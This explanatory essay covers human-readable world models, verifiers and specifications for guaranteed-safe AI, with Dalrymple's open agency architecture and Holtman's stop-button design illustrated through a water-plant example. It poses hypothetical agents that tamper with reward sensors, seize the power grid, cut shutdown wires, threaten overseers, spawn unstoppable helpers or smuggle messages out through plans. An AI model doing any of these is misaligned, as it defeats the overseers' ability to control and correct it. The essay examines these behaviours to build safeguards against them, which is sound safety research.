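# World models that people and AI systems can both read, as a basis for specifying goals

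## What is a world model that people and AI systems can both read?

A world model describes the states the world can be in and how actions and events change them. People use it to predict consequences. An epidemic simulator, for example, tracks the numbers of infected and immune people, and its rules determine how those numbers would change if a government closed the schools.

Some AI safety researchers propose writing the goals of powerful AI systems in terms of such a model. People would write the model, or at least check it, and use its vocabulary to state which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system could then carry out a plan only if a proof, or some comparable calculation, showed that the plan was acceptable according to the model. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea at length. It adds that people have to be able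 to trust the model, so ideally they should be able to understand it.

The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, answered questions about toy blocks on a table. Hand-built models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Other researchers turned to neural networks that learn a model from data. *Business World Model* (2026) dates the first attempts to around 1990. Dalrymple and his co-authors want to return to explicit models, and they expect machines to write much of them.

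### A water-treatment plant

Suppose a town draws all its drinking water from one treatment plant, and an AI system schedules the plant's maintenance. The plant's state is Working, Degraded or Failed. Each week the system chooses one of two actions, servicing the plant or leaving it running. If left running, a Working plant may become Degraded and a Degraded plant may fail. Servicing returns a Working or Degraded plant to Working. These rules for how the state changes are already a world model. In the notation of *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the model is a distribution p(next state | present state, action). The system may not see the state directly, only observations such as pressure readings, which depend on the state but don't fully reveal it.

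A model's ontology consists of the kinds of objects, properties and relations it can represent. This model's ontology contains only a plant and its condition, which can take three values. It has no repair crew, river or storage tank, so nobody can use it to ask about the fish downstream.

A trajectory is a whole course of events, such as the plant being Working and left running, then Degraded and serviced, then Working again. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation, such as "service the plant whenever the readings suggest it is Degraded". A plan, here a fixed calendar of service weeks, is the simplest kind of policy. A specification defines which outcomes or trajectories are acceptable, perhaps those in which the plant never enters Failed during the coming year. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a policy meets the specification according to the model. It may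 also produce a certificate, meaning evidence that is much easier to check than to find.

### Rules about outputs and rules about outcomes

A manager who distrusts the scheduler might start by limiting it to X hours of maintenance orders a month. Anyone can enforce this rule by adding up the hours, without knowing anything about water. But a scheduler that orders no maintenance also follows the rule, while the plant wears out. The rule can also block a long overhaul that would have prevented a breakdown.

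The manager mainly wants the town not to lose clean water, and nobody can tell from the order form alone whether an order will prevent that. To judge an order before it goes out, somebody needs an account of how maintenance affects the plant and how the plant's condition affects the water supply. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, while people often care about the relation between inputs and outcomes.

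Software engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, and a specification as a description that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. (AI safety researchers use "specification" for the condition on outcomes, which is closer to Jackson's "requirement".) Jackson and Pamela Zave linked the two through domain knowledge, and *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) writes their scheme as D, S ⊨ R. This means that if the domain assumptions D hold and the machine satisfies the specification S, the requirement R must hold.

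For the plant, the requirement R is that the town does not lose clean water. The specification S is that the scheduler orders a service in any week when the readings indicate Degraded. The domain knowledge D has to include the claims that the readings are right, that crews turn up when called, and that a Degraded plant lasts until they arrive. If the crews go on strike, the town loses clean water even though the scheduler follows S. D serves as the world model here, and nobody proves it. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) quotes Zave and Jackson's condition that somebody has "checked informally" that the domain knowledge is true of the environment.

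Output rules are still good enough for some jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and recommend such cases as early work because they need little world modelling. More open-ended goals need a lot of it, even when they sound modest. For example, some researchers want AI systems to preserve people's options instead of pursuing a fixed objective. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that computing whether people keep their options requires a model that already contains the people, the options and the consequences.

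### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" and build it from a world model, a specification and a verifier. An appendix turns each into a mathematical object. Let S be the set of states, A the actions and O the observations. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The other parts are then:

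- The world model, m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. For a Degraded plant left running, one such distribution gives the chances that the plant will be Degraded or Failed next week, along with the chances of various sensor readings. The definition allows a whole set of distributions because engineers may have no grounds for settling on one.
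- The specification, ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], takes a policy and a model and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the plant, this could be the lowest probability, across the distributions in the model, that the plant stays out of Failed all year.
- The verifier computes or estimates that number. The system passes if the result lies in a range that people have declared permissible.

The ceiling of 1 is meant to make it possible to satisfy a specification completely, which would relieve the pressure to keep optimising. For example, "enough clean water for every household" can be satisfied completely, unlike "as much clean water as possible". Under the proposal, the specification should also express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the model should cover every future effect of the AI system that bears on the specification. This last condition is demanding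 because the modellers may leave out only the effects they know to be irrelevant.

The scheduler itself can remain a black box, provided that some mechanism restricts it to approved plans. People read the model instead of the scheduler's policy because the model may be simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than any policy that plays it well. They concede that it is an empirical question whether the model or the policy is easier to make readable in a given domain.

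### The plant in equations, diagrams and sentences

A formal notation has exact rules for what counts as a well-formed expression and for what each expression means. The plant's simplest formal model is a pair of equations for the weeks when nobody services it: P(Degraded next week | Working) = d and P(Failed next week | Degraded) = f. A probabilistic program, meaning a program in which some steps are random, expresses the same model in a form that a computer can run:

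```
def next_week(condition, action):
    if action == "service" and condition != "Failed":
        return "Working"
    if condition == "Working":
        return "Degraded" if flip(d) else "Working"
    if condition == "Degraded":
        return "Failed" if flip(f) else "Degraded"
    return "Failed"
```

Here flip(d) comes out true with probability d. A machine can run the program a million times or calculate the chances exactly.

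A causal graph is another formal option. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows show which variables directly affect which. For example, maintenance and the weather both affect the plant's condition, which affects the town's supply. An equation at each node gives its value from the nodes that feed into it. The graph's purpose is to predict the effects of interventions. To see what happens without maintenance, an engineer replaces the equation for maintenance with the value "none", leaves everything upstream unchanged and recomputes everything downstream.

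Dalrymple and colleagues use this to sketch a formal definition of harm. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also includes a default utility for what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. So skipping the spring service harms the town if the water fails, having water is the default, and the service would have kept it flowing. They offer the definition as a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex model would be hard.

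Semi-formal models keep the structure of formal ones but define the parts less exactly. For the plant, this might be the same graph with a sentence attached to each box ("Degraded: at least one filter performs below its rating") and a rough likelihood on each arrow. A machine can follow the arrows and combine the likelihoods, but it has no exact rule for deciding whether a filter slightly below its rating on one cold morning counts as degraded. Engineers use notations like this every day, including SCDL, which the car-industry standards body ASAM (2021) publishes for describing vehicle safety architecture.

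The model could be written in plain text: "The plant normally runs well. If nobody services it, it wears, and a badly worn plant can break down without much warning." Everybody roughly understands this, but two engineers could disagree about what "badly" means. A language model can draw conclusions from it, though no exact rule determines which conclusions follow. How much of a world model can stay in this form is an open question for projects such as the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose as a system that explains the world without acting in it.

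Fewer people can understand more formal notations. *Requirements Specification*, a set of course slides from UC Irvine, says that formal notations remove ambiguity but are difficult for the customer to understand.

### Legibility and accuracy

A model is legible if a competent person can say what each part refers to and what would make it wrong. Exact syntax does not make a model legible. In the program above, "Failed" is only a string of letters, because it lacks what Zave and Jackson call a designation. *Terminology*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, explains that a designation is an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. Suppose the designation of "Failed" is "no water fit to drink leaves the plant". A waterworks engineer can now object that the specification is stricter than the manager intended, because the town has a storage tank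 and a short failure would not leave anyone without water. She can also object that a burst main would take the plant from Working to Failed in an afternoon, a step to which the program gives no probability.

People therefore need some explanation in ordinary language to read even a fully formal model. *Software and System Modeling Based on a Unified Formal Semantics* (2014) notes that the formal meaning of a notation usually cannot be communicated to its users, who have to make do with an informal interpretation.

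Readability and predictive accuracy are separate properties. The three-state model is easy to read but might be badly wrong. An example of the opposite case is the hypothetical program in *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), which multiplies integers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes all of its tests, but the only theory anyone has of it is the table itself, so the tests give no reason to trust it on the next pair of numbers. A pocket calculator might pass the same tests, and people trust it because they also have a general account of why it works for every pair.

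Researchers at Harvard and MIT found a similar problem in a real system, a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, and Quanta Magazine reports that it had never learned a coherent map. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that draws on 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show whether a world model is safe.

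Worden goes further and holds that no tractable theory of a large neural network is possible. The lookup table does not establish this, because a network may contain regularities that an arbitrary table lacks. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the automatic extraction of readable code from networks as a serious alternative to their own approach.

Legibility and accuracy can also conflict, especially when the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using a model that predicts less. For example, the model could list the things a repair crew might do without estimating how likely each one is, and the verifier would approve a plan only if it is acceptable in every listed case. This keeps the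 model readable, but the verifier would reject some plans that would have worked.

### Other things called world models

Machine learning researchers usually use the term differently. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how an agent's actions affect it, typically one the system has learned. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

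Some researchers use "world model" to mean whatever a network represents in its own weights. When they looked inside language models for a coherent picture of, say, a game board, they mostly found what Quanta Magazine in 2025 called "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that can contradict one another. Even a coherent internal picture would be awkward to use for stating goals, because people would have to find its parts before they could refer to them. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) contrasts explaining a trained network after the fact with building a system that people can audit by design. A legible world model is closer to the second. It is a document or program outside the AI system's network. An AI system may well have written it, but people can open, dispute and correct it.

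A world model can be called "explicit" even if people can't read it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) applies "explicit world model" to systems such as MuZero and Dreamer, which have a separate learned component for predicting what actions will do. That component is explicit in that engineers can identify it and run it, but its contents are numbers, with nothing specifying what each one stands for.

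Some world models are learned simulators. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, and World Labs' Marble generates three-dimensional scenes. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 can produce video, predict the effects of actions or propose actions, depending on how its users run it. *Solaris* (2026) calls simulators built on video generation "video world models", because work on them does not usually aim at abstract representations or planning. Such a simulator could show water running from a kitchen tap in perfect detail without having a variable for whether the water is safe to drink.

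*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "visual plausibility trap" and warns that every system trained or tested in a flawed simulator inherits the flaw. On policy, it argues that rules about outputs are not enough unless somebody has also established that the learned environment is valid for its intended use, a problem similar to the manager's at the plant.

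### The two ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues rate ways of obtaining a world model on a scale from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The examples from the plant are not from their paper.

| Level | World model | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | A scheduler trained on old maintenance logs |
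| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts next week's readings |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by humans | A generator that people compare with engineers' own models of wear |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted by machine, that human experts audit in full | The short program above, once engineers have been through every line |
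| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Three states that provably cover everything the pumps and pipes can do |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The limit on maintenance hours |

Legible models sit at Level 3 almost by definition. At Level 2, people may be able to read any single model that the generator produces, but they do not read the whole range of models it could produce. A Level 4 model is also a sound abstraction, meaning a simplified model that leaves out no behaviour of the detailed model it stands for. The burst main shows that the short program is not a sound abstraction. Physics would not be enough in any case. The paper points out that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone, and toxicity is a large part of the question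 for drinking water.

Level 5 seems odd as the highest level, since it has no model. It makes sense for properties that hold whatever the world does, such as a cap on orders, but it doesn't help a manager whose concern is the town's water. The paper's placements are also sometimes hard to follow. It puts models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, but an ordinary hand-written model of a plant comes with no proof from physics, as Level 4 requires, and is plainly a model, which rules out Level 5. Level 3 seems to fit the paper's definitions better. The paper places programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

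Specifications have a scale of their own, from 0 to 7.

| Level | Specification | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The scheduler does what it learned to do |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions | A panel rates the proposed schedules |
| 2 | Natural language, as a black-box AI system interprets it | "Keep the town's water safe" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties | The plant never enters Failed this year |
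| 4 | Formal logic whose terms partly rest on neural networks | "Clean" means whatever a trained classifier accepts |
| 5 | Conditions that AI systems assemble from parts, all of which people audit | Machine-drafted clauses on supply and contamination, each checked by an engineer |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive safety | A full formal account of how the water could harm the town |
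| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people want, in every context | The same account, extended to all of life |

People can fully read specifications at Levels 3, 5 and 6. At Level 2, they can read the sentence but not how the black box interprets it, so the specification seems more readable than it is. At Level 4, people can inspect the logic, and the problem is limited to particular words such as "clean".

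A specification can refer only to what the model contains. The paper notes that a robust rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on all kinds of facts. For the plant, three states are enough to specify "never enters Failed", but a comprehensive account of harm from drinking water would need contaminants, pipes, hospitals and the people who drink the water. Each addition gives the engineers more to read.

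## How would an AI system be limited to plans inside a trusted model?

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that could help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody might cause a global catastrophe with powerful AI, without causing one itself. The post is an early draft, and he has since replaced much of it with the plan for his Safeguarded AI programme, which he still counts as an open agency architecture.

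The design separates jobs that a single neural network often does together. One stage learns how the world works and what people want, another searches for plans inside the resulting model, and a third acts in real time. Dalrymple cites MuZero as evidence that this separation need not reduce performance much. MuZero plans with its own learned model, and he thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, though he admits that nobody trained its model to be readable.

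The name "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, who argues in *The Open Agency Model* that big tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug already involve many skills and lines of accountability. He argues that merging the planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process would have drawbacks and wouldn't simplify anything. His architecture describes roles but not which systems fill them.

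### From a draft model to a running policy

Suppose a region with forty treatment plants like the one in the example wants an AI system to run its water supply. In Dalrymple's architecture, AI "modellers" draft the world model from data and from people's ideas, and people review the drafts much as programmers review code. Some modellers search for trajectories that the model allows but that would astonish a human, such as a Failed plant that repairs itself overnight. Other AI systems, the "elicitors", help people express their wishes in the model's vocabulary. They also search for trajectories that satisfy every wish expressed so far but that people would hate, such as one in which the region's water is clean because the system has evicted everyone who lives upstream.

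A reinforcement learning system then looks for policies that score well in the model, while a simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong and gives formal guarantees about what it finds. Stakeholders receive a report on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then vote on whether to deploy it. Once deployed, the top-level policy makes only broad decisions and hands detailed jobs to other policies, each with a narrow task and a very short time horizon.

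Stakeholders will want different things, so an algorithm has to pick a compromise. Dalrymple's later version starts the bargaining from a randomly chosen person's wishes, but allows only changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. A commenter objected that two fanatics could block every change. If Gregg and Jeff each consider the world worse whenever a heretic's life improves, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, then any improvement in anyone's life makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own standards. Some rule about whose objections count seems necessary, and choosing it is a political decision that the algorithm can't make for the stakeholders.

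### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple bases the plan on four hypotheses, and says that if any is false, people would find out before deployment and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that AI systems can learn a purely descriptive model of the world that is broad and accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can understand this model as well as they understand existing science. A trained network will contain more than people can understand, so Dalrymple would discard the excess and let only the rest affect the world. He expects this to work for models but not for policies, for the same reason as in the chess example. If the hypothesis is false, people have to choose between a model they can read and one that is good enough. The readable model may fail harmlessly, with uncertainties so wide that no useful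 policy passes.

According to the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, people can write down a set of understandable features of trajectories that is enough for safety. Each feature has a value of at most zero, which is the best possible. If all the values are near zero, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe. The hypothesis also requires that existing science offer a feasible way to bring them all near zero. This requires much less than a theory of everything people value. Dalrymple wants a property that at least rules out everyone's death and perhaps guarantees each person the resources for their previous standard of living. He is optimistic partly because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising boundaries, such as the one between a living thing and its surroundings. The hypothesis could fail because every list of features that ensures safety is impossible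 to satisfy, in which case the search would find nothing. It could also fail because people approve a list that omits a catastrophe.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that engineers could train policies for which a formally verified algorithm, the verifier, can bound performance in the model with high confidence, and could do so soon enough that a sufficiently large coalition would gain by switching to this approach. AI systems may supply guesses that speed up the verifier, but those guesses can't make it accept a wrong answer. If the hypothesis is false, the verifier runs out of time or returns bounds too loose to justify using the policy, so the policy stays confined.

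Finally, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that designers can limit a learning agent's concern to a fixed period, so that an agent that performs well has no reason to lock in its preferred future. Dalrymple is "pretty confident" of this. If it is false, a policy that looks good over the chosen period may entrench itself beyond that period, and the reviewers would have to rely on the specification to detect this.

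The claim that failures will be flops is convincing for model checking, because everybody can see when a certificate is missing. It is less convincing for the two hypotheses about sufficiency, because a specification that omits a catastrophe produces certificates just as readily as a complete one, and so does a model that is confidently wrong. The only safeguards in those cases are the people who review the documents and the AI systems that search for surprising or objectionable trajectories, and they might miss something. In 2023, Dalrymple gave the plan as a whole about a 30% chance of working in time.

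### Checking the model instead of the plan

A plan for forty plants could be too complicated for anyone to follow, and a plan for making the world safe from dangerous AI would be far more complicated. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (August 2023), Dalrymple proposes that people check the ontology and the specification, written in a formal language they can read, and that a machine check the plan against both. People would then not have to rely on following the plan itself. He argues that "scientific principles and requirements are vastly simpler than engineering blueprints". For example, the physics of how water loses pressure in a pipe fits on a page, as does a requirement that no household goes without clean water for more than a day, but the pumping schedule that meets the requirement might run to a million lines.

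An untrusted superintelligent system can search for a plan, but it has to deliver a certificate along with the plan, and a small program checks the certificate step by step. People have to trust this program, so engineers would verify it by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean. They would also limit how complex a plan may be, so that the system can't use it to smuggle out a message large enough to contain another superintelligence. The plan may still be too big for people to understand, but it would be much smaller than the system that wrote it.

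In training from human feedback, a system earns reward when people like what they see, which encourages outputs that fool them. Under Dalrymple's proposal, people would instead watch simulated consequences only to notice safety properties missing from the specification. Their approval would not count toward the planner's score, so the planner would have no incentive to impress them.

A commenter on the 2022 post doubted that any of this helps. People evaluate formal statements badly, the commenter argued, even ones only a few hundred lines long, and they still need informal judgement to decide whether a specification would lead to good things, so they could just judge the plan directly. Dalrymple answered that informal judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person, even across scenarios that should count as the same. He added that laws draw increasingly formal lines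 around harmful behaviour and seem to have reduced it a great deal. The comparison is fair, but courts can decide what a statute means in cases its drafters never imagined, while a verifier applies the specification as written.

### Limits on the objective

A correct proof is of little use if the specification rewards the wrong thing, because a strong planner will find whatever plan scores best. Dalrymple's list therefore begins by narrowing the goal to preventing catastrophe and perhaps carrying out a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. He then adds several limits on how the system scores plans, mainly to stop it from seeking power it doesn't need.

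The score has to be bounded at both ends. In an example from Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a factory agent gets its score from a sensor that counts paperclips. The agent can make paperclips, or it can tamper with the sensor so that the count reads 10^10000. Even with a 1% chance of success, tampering has a far higher expected score than making as many paperclips as possible. Holtman's remedy is to count at most, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, which is a high estimate of what the factory could produce. This limits what the agent can gain by tampering, while the factory still loses production. Dalrymple suggests going further and using a score with only two values, depending on whether a catastrophe happened.

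The score also has to apply to whole trajectories, including the actions taken, not just the final state of the world. If the specification for the region's water based the score only on whether every plant was Working on 31 December, a planner could let half of them fail in June, or force repair crews to work at gunpoint, without lowering the score.

A planner with a bounded score would still choose the plan most likely to succeed, and in an uncertain world, more power almost always raises the probability of success. Suppose ordinary maintenance has a 98.4% probability of keeping the water clean, and seizing control of the electricity grid first raises this to 99.6%. A planner that maximises the probability would seize the grid. Dalrymple would cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that both plans score the same.

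The cap works only if some acceptable plan can reach it. If ordinary maintenance reached only 95%, the planner would still gain by taking the grid. A cap of 98% also allows a 2% chance of failure each time. If people ran ten independent plans, each with a 98% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 82%. That may be acceptable for a water company but hardly for human survival, so the cap would have to depend on what is at stake.

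With the cap, the two plans score the same, and the planner might first find the one that seizes the grid. Dalrymple therefore adds a penalty for departing from the status quo, which is the course the world would take if no powerful AI system did anything. Seizing the grid is a large departure, so that plan loses points.

But this penalty also gives the planner an incentive to control things that have nothing to do with its task, just to keep them on their expected course. Suppose the model predicts that, without AI, the head of the repair crews will retire in May. If the new system makes her job easier, she may decide to stay. That would be a departure from the status quo, so the planner has a reason to push her out in May.

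Dalrymple's answer is Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, meaning a list of possibilities without probabilities, like the one for the repair crew. The planner would have to limit the largest departure across all of these possibilities. In some of them the head of the crews would have retired, and in others she would have stayed, so pushing her out is a departure in the second group. If the planner leaves her alone, she does roughly what she would have done anyway, so not interfering is the best way to keep the largest departure small. But this argument requires the model to match each possible world with AI to a world without it, and to measure how far apart the two are.

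The last limit is a timer. Researchers have long worried about shutdown buttons because an agent with a goal has a reason to stop people from pressing them. With a timer, nothing that happens after a set date counts towards the system's score, so a plan to gain power helps only if it raises the score before then. People can also change course between runs. When a commenter asked what would stop the system from persuading people to ignore the timer, Dalrymple replied that it would gain nothing by doing so unless training had given it some other goal, and that formal verification is meant to rule out such goals. He added that he hopes the policy will care "quite a lot" about shutting itself down gracefully on time.

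How much the timer helps depends on its length. In the 2023 list, Dalrymple argues that power-seeking would have to bring benefits within a short period. The 2022 post suggests that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy decades, which is long enough for the system to benefit from gaining a great deal of power.

### Planning in a deliberately false model

Dalrymple wants the planner's model to be as true as people can make it and to represent the remaining uncertainty honestly. Holtman gets some of the same safety properties by deliberately making part of the model false. His agent learns about the world it is in, which he calls the learning world, and uses what it learns to build a planning world inside its computer. Designers make the planning world differ from reality in chosen ways. The agent works out the best action in the planning world, then performs it in the real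 one.

His stop button shows how this works. Let the agent run a water plant for ten weeks and earn one point for each week of clean water. It expects that with a probability of one half, an operator will press the button at the end of week two, after which it earns nothing. It could also spend week one cutting the button's wire, which earns nothing that week but lets it run safely until week ten. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

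| Option | Expected points if the button works in the planning world | Expected points if the button does nothing in the planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Run the plant normally | 2 + ½ × 8 = 6 | 10 |
| Cut the wire first | 9 | 9 |

An agent that plans in an accurate model cuts the wire. Holtman's agent plans in a world where the button has no effect, so cutting the wire just wastes a week, and it leaves the button alone. The real button does work. Outside the planning world, the agent has a mode, which is "go" or "stop", and its policy is:

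π(o, s, m) = π*(s) if m = go, and the null action if m = stop

Here o is the record of past observations, s is the present state, m is the mode, and π* is the best policy in the planning world. The mode switches permanently to "stop" when somebody presses the button, after a maximum number of steps (in case the people in charge become unable to press it), or when the agent's expected score in the planning world passes a maximum. Holtman includes this third trigger because a sudden jump in expected success suggests a sudden jump in power, perhaps from an intelligence explosion. Dalrymple's 98% cap removes the reward for excessive power instead of shutting the agent down.

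The planning world is a false model, but safety can be built on it because it is part of a specification for the agent, in the engineer's sense of a description of what to build. Holtman explains this with a dice game in which the score is the sum of two dice. Suppose two ones come up and the player writes down twelve. This refutes the model of the game if the model is a theory, but if the model is a specification of how to play, the player has made a mistake. Similarly, when the real button works, this is not evidence against the design, because the engineers never meant the planning world to describe the button correctly.

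Most of the planning world still has to be accurate, however, including what the agent learns about how pumps, money and people behave. Holtman's main warning concerns this part. Suppose the agent considers threatening people unless they help it with its goal. The people in its planning world don't know that their button does nothing, so they behave as real people would. The agent may therefore predict that its threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button. This gives it an indirect reason to prevent people from switching it off, though it has no direct one. If human overseers would win every race to the button, the plan also fails in the model, and the agent drops it. If they might lose, the limit on expected score may stop the agent from trying, but Holtman accepts that it may not.

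An agent could also build a helper to improve its score, and it would have no reason to give the helper a stop button. Pressing the main agent's button would then leave the helper running. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved. In Dalrymple's architecture, the narrow policies that do the detailed work have short time limits. These limits only cover helpers that the designers planned for, so the specification would have to exclude any other helpers.

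Holtman's button does not require people to understand the planning world, and he discusses agents whose planning world is almost a black box. If the planning world is a list of recognisable objects, however, designers can also edit it, for example by giving the people in it powerful weapons so that the agent expects to lose any fight. Holtman cautions that this edit may make some agents more dangerous in the real world, since people's behaviour in the planning world can affect the agent's choices in ways that are hard to foresee.

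Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, approach shutdown through the agent's preferences instead of its model. They propose training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten weeks of clean water to ten weeks of dirty water, but has no preference between a ten-week trajectory and a twenty-week one. They hope that an agent with these preferences won't resist shutdown. The method depends on training producing the intended preferences, and Dalrymple would want a verifier to establish that kind of claim.

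### Can anyone specify manipulation?

The hardest objection to Dalrymple's list came from the computer engineer Wei Dai, who had earlier described a possible catastrophe in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". A specification of "no catastrophe" should exclude this but still allow the many acceptable ways people change one another's minds. Dai thinks a checker would need to know what people really value, or what counts as correct reasoning in philosophy, to tell a good argument from a manipulative one. It is much less clear how an engineer would specify "a notice misled the public" than how she would specify the failure of a water plant.

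Dalrymple replied that the superintelligent planner may argue only that a certain policy, combined with the model, satisfies the specification. It never argues with people about values, which they settle earlier, while writing the specification. Any AI systems that help them at that stage should be no smarter than humans. He expects the penalty for departing from the status quo and the uncertainty about human behaviour to steer the search for a policy away from propaganda. He concedes that somebody could replace this uncertainty with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, and that the resulting policy would probably try to persuade people. He classes this as misuse, to be handled by controlling who can build such systems.

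The reply works for the planner in the box. The deployed policy is protected because the model leaves out how people behave, but this omission also rules out some useful safety proofs. If a pipe breaks and the water is unsafe, the utility has to tell residents to boil it. A proof that they stay healthy has to assume that most of them will read the notice and follow it. The model can supply this assumption only if it predicts how people respond to messages, and it then describes some of what persuades them. Perhaps modellers can include a little of this without including enough for manipulation, but somebody would have to show how much is safe.

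The shutdown timer depends on the same issue. Dalrymple notes that the timer lets people change course only if the specification keeps most of them "physically and mentally intact", and if Dai is right, nobody knows how to specify "mentally intact".

Dai also asked what "divergence" from the status quo means. The list does not define it. Anything an AI system does will have butterfly effects, and the penalty has to allow these while ruling out propaganda. Another commenter suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary, because the scheme already requires global agreement to follow the plans, and that a short time limit makes changes to people's values less likely. The commenter admitted that this did not directly answer the question.

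A definition would need a list of variables and a measure of how much a change in each one matters. If the list includes individual gusts of wind, all plans soon diverge from the status quo by about the same amount, and the penalty does not favor any of them. If the list contains only important variables, someone has to decide which ones are important. That is easier than writing down all of human values, and a committee could probably agree on many entries. But the list would have to include public opinion, along with a rule for which changes to it are acceptable, so Dai's problem returns.

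The meaning of "catastrophe" also depends on how long the system must prevent one. A commenter described a future in which small machines have taken everything apart and use the material to run computations that include detailed records of the old world. That future could be disastrous or wonderful depending on what the computations are, which is very hard to specify. But if the system guards against catastrophe only for a limited time, a hostile AI system can wait until that time is over. The commenter proposed that the system block all powerful AI systems except those that human experts have approved with a cryptographic key, and Dalrymple said that this was what he had in mind. This fits his definition of the status quo, in which no powerful AI system acts, but it would be a very noticeable intervention for the people whose projects it blocks.

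### Does finding the plan already require an aligned AI?

One commenter on the 2022 post restated part of the plan using a small task: a machine should put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and do nothing else of consequence. People would build a model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They would then ask for a policy that provably succeeds with fairly high probability in every model within a set around that one. The commenter liked that a logical statement could express the task, but said that finding such a policy is more or less the same job as building and aligning an artificial general intelligence. A system capable of finding one might also find policies that satisfy the statement only because of some gap between the model and reality.

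Dalrymple had anticipated a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who had argued against related schemes that at least one compartment must contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Dalrymple agrees that one compartment does and says it is the planning stage, which the specification and the verifier direct. This answers part of the objection, because people could use a plan from a misaligned planner if the certificate holds, just as a mathematician can accept a proof from a dishonest colleague after checking each line. The only alignment they need is a specification that describes the right goal. The worry about adversarial pressure remains, since a verifier compares the plan with the model and has no access to the world.

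Another commenter thought the danger came earlier, in the learning stage, and that the central problem was to build a system that gains understanding people lack without that system killing them. Dalrymple answered that the learning stage would mostly consolidate science that people already have, and that the new ideas would come from engineering, during planning. He allowed that some gaps would need patching, where an AI system could infer from the best available theory that the real dynamics must be different, but he guessed that there aren't many. The plan depends heavily on this guess, because a planner that can infer where the model is wrong can look for effects that the model's readers don't know about.

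A small working example would help. The commenter who brought up strawberries argued that if sets of models can allow useful plans while excluding dangerous ones, a toy example should show it. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and said that such a demonstration was on his list. Dalrymple also agreed with someone who found the whole plan too ambitious and wanted to start by steering worlds far simpler than ours. *Gaia Network*, a later proposal, likewise looks for an incremental route to the architecture.

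## Do an AI system's concepts match the ones people use to state goals?

Dalrymple's architecture has people state their goals in a model whose vocabulary they understand. But AI systems would draft much of that model, and a system that learns may develop its own vocabulary. It would then have to apply a goal containing words like "Working", "clean" or "harm" to a model that has no entries for them.

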